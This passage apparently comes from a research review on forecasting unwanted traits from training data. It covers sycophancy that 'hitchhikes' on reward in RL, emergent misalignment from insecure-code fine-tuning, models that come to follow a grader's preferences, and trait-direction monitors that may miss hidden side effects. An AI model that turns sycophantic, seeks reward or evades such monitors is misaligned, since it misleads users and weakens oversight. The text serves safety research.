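Forecasts that rely on individual features late in the network are most at risk. For example, the transfer score of Zhang, Wang and colleagues may no longer describe the finished model if fine-tuning alters what the features it uses respond to. The score's correlations with exam performance suggest that it often still does. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues' prompt overlap explained far more of the shifts in activations at a middle layer than at the final one, as one would expect if late layers change most.

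The projection difference seems less likely to become outdated during training, because it usually relies on a direction averaged over many answers, which should be steadier than a single feature. In the Llama and OLMo-3 tests described earlier, directions from an earlier version of the model also changed behaviour when added to a later one. But a direction that still changes behaviour may no longer measure the trait accurately, because training can shift every answer along it without changing the trait. This matters most for anyone who monitors a run with a direction extracted at the start.

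Chopra's tasks were also ordinary, and he measured drift on text from the training task. His results show that the model's features moved, but not whether a forecast of sycophancy or malice would have failed.

### Whether narrowly tuned models are typical

The shift in activations that narrow fine-tuning causes can contain information about the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran random text unrelated to the training data through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the model's activations, the model produced text that resembled the training data in format and content. A language-model agent with access to these differences identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly better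 than agents that could only question the model.

They found such traces in models trained on false facts, emergently misaligned models and student models from subliminal learning, among others. They suspect overfitting, because mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces. They therefore warn that narrowly tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models trained more broadly, such as chat models.

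The test models are realistic enough for a developer who fine-tunes on several thousand examples of one kind. The warning applies when someone uses them to predict the effects of training on a large, varied dataset.

The constant shift that narrow training leaves in activations weakens the activation evidence most. Soligo's and Nadaf's teams found shared misalignment directions in models trained on narrow bad advice, and this shift could be part of what those models share. It would also make the projection difference look more accurate than it would after varied training, because that measure treats every test question as equally relevant to the training data, which is nearly true if activations move the same way on all text. This is an inference, since Minder's team did not test forecasts. The filtering results on OpenAssistant and on OLMo 2's preference data are less likely to be affected,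 because both datasets are broad.

Among the gradient-similarity studies, those on subliminal learning and insecure code also used narrow training data, but SafeTulu came from nearly a million varied examples, so the best evidence for gradient similarity is less affected. Hunter and colleagues' trials, with 50 examples per trait, are as affected as any in the activation literature.

Mixing in ordinary data may hide a side effect without removing it, as Dubiński's tests with code templates showed. If mixing also weakens the traces, a monitor that depends on them could miss the hidden side effect.

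### When the model writes its own training data

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can score every training answer in advance, but in reinforcement learning, a similarity computed before training covers only the first batch. The model writes the answers during training, a grader rewards them, and each update changes the answers the model writes next.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for how a trait changes from one step to the next. Let s be an answer's score for the trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Then

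change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω · Δs).

The covariance is positive when training raises the probability of answers that show more of the trait. In the second term, Δs is the change in a given answer's score. Biologists know the formula as the Price equation, which describes how a trait spreads through a population under natural selection.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are sycophantic and score 1, and the rest score 0. If a training step multiplies the probability of each sycophantic answer by 1.2, their share rises to 48%. The covariance between the multiplier and the score is then 0.08, which equals the change in the average score. Sycophancy can increase this way even if the reward isn't based on it, as long as sycophantic answers tend to get higher rewards. The paper calls this hitchhiking.

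The second term is zero for a trait that a judge scores from the text, because a sycophantic sentence is sycophantic whichever checkpoint produced it. It can be nonzero for a trait measured as a projection onto a direction, since training may rotate the direction that represents the trait. Soubki and colleagues note that tracking the trait may then require a new direction at each checkpoint. In their experiment with activations, they avoided this problem by training only the layers above the one where they measured the trait, so the experiment can't show how quickly trait directions become outdated in normal training.

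To test the formula on sycophancy, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, which was an answer suggested by another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They ran 100 updates at each of five levels of hint accuracy, from 10% to 90%, and measured how readily the model would follow a wrong hint. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Guessing among four options is right only 25% of the time, so a model that could not do the arithmetic would earn more reward by following these hints.

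The summed covariances closely matched the measured rise in sycophancy, but they aren't a forecast, because ω requires the updated model. A forecaster would have to estimate it. To first order,

log ω ≈ η · (gradient of the answer's loss · gradient of the training loss),

so gradient similarity could supply the missing number for one step. That link is an inference from the earlier formulas, not a result of the paper. It would have to be recomputed as training goes on, because the answers, the gradients and the relationship between the trait and the reward all change. In GRPO, the method the team used, each answer's reward counts relative to the other answers to the same prompt. Once all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, that prompt no longer selects for anything.

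The starting model still limits what training can do. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues found that a trait correlated with reward became more common only if some of the answers already showed it. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which the model's state before reinforcement learning strongly influences what training amplifies. Measuring how often a trait occurs before training is therefore worthwhile, but a low rate does not guarantee that the trait will stay rare. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reasoning aimed at the reward itself can start out very rare and still take over if the training tasks are diverse enough.

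Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It also predicts that, for a given amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If so, a forecast made from one environment at a time could miss a trait that is favoured because it is useful in all of them.

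These dynamics may differ between models. Apollo Research and OpenAI took checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, taught each one what its grader and another authority prefer, and recorded whose preferences it followed. Later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 and did not find this effect.

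Other work suggests that reinforcement learning may be quite regular once it is under way. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) approximated the total update to each weight matrix by its single most important direction and recovered over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance. This direction also developed almost linearly. Extrapolating from a short early part of the run made training up to 2.5 times as fast while keeping more than 96% of reasoning performance. The results held across 13 models and 10 algorithms.

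That is the best evidence that an early measurement can hold until the end of training, though it comes from the beginning of a run, not before it. It also concerns the skill that the training rewards, while a side effect could depend on parts of the update that contribute almost nothing to reasoning. *The Path Not Taken* reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards rotates the main directions of the weight matrices very little and changes different weights than SFT does. Trait directions may therefore last longer under reinforcement learning than under SFT, but stable weight directions don't guarantee stable activation directions.

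### Gradients from the last layers only

Reddy's filter computes gradients for the last four blocks of the model, while fine-tuning usually changes all of them. The full dot product sums over every layer, so the filter misses the earlier layers' terms. If the earlier layers contributed +5 to the similarity between insecure code and malicious advice and the last four blocks contributed −1, the full dot product would be +4, but the filter would compute −1 and forecast the wrong direction.

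This may have contributed to the failure on insecure code, but that is an inference. Changes in early layers pass through every later layer, and Mukherjee's team found that unsafe advice spread more readily when they trained only the layers nearest the input. In Chopra's experiments, refusal training produced three unusually disruptive directions of drift at layer 7 and only one at layer 22. He concludes that safety training disproportionately affects early layers, although overall feature drift was larger at layer 22.

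Leaving out the early layers' gradients may not explain the result of the insecure-code test. The last blocks receive the activations that the early layers produce, so their gradients contain some information about what happens earlier. SafeTulu worked without gradients from the early layers, even though its target was the loss of safety training. When Reddy's team added more blocks in their mathematics test, accuracy barely improved. But that test concerned an intended effect of training, and different layers could matter for an indirect side effect. Repeating the insecure-code test with the gradients of all layers would show whether the shortcut was to blame.

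### Measuring again during training

Repeated measurements on the same run could show when each forecast expires. The best subject would be a model that reliably becomes misaligned, such as Qwen3-235B, with one copy trained on insecure code and another on secure code. Before training, a researcher would use a system prompt to obtain harmful answers to a fixed set of questions, together with harmless answers to the same questions. Every few steps, the researcher would then measure three things in both copies:

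- the dot product between the gradient of the training data and the gradient of the harmful answers minus that of the harmless ones;
- the activations' position along the original trait direction and along one extracted afresh;
- behaviour on ordinary questions, and on questions with a code template or an adversarial prompt.

If the dot product for insecure code is higher than for secure code from step zero, training pushes toward misalignment from the start, even though the behaviour appears late, and better targets or more layers might make the early forecast work. If the difference appears only a few steps before the behaviour changes, a developer will have to train for a while before gradients are informative. The prompts with templates would help show whether the behaviour changes late or is only detected late by the ordinary questions.

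Comparing the activation direction extracted before training with one extracted later shows whether the old direction still works. If both track the trait equally well, the old direction is good enough for the whole run. If only the new one does, the projection difference may still rank datasets correctly, but a monitor based on the old direction will give false readings.

The same measurements would show how much training a good forecast requires. DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed aligned on the ordinary test for the first eight of 40 steps. A forecast made at step 5 would take an eighth of the run's training, use the developer's own data and model, and leave time to stop the run.
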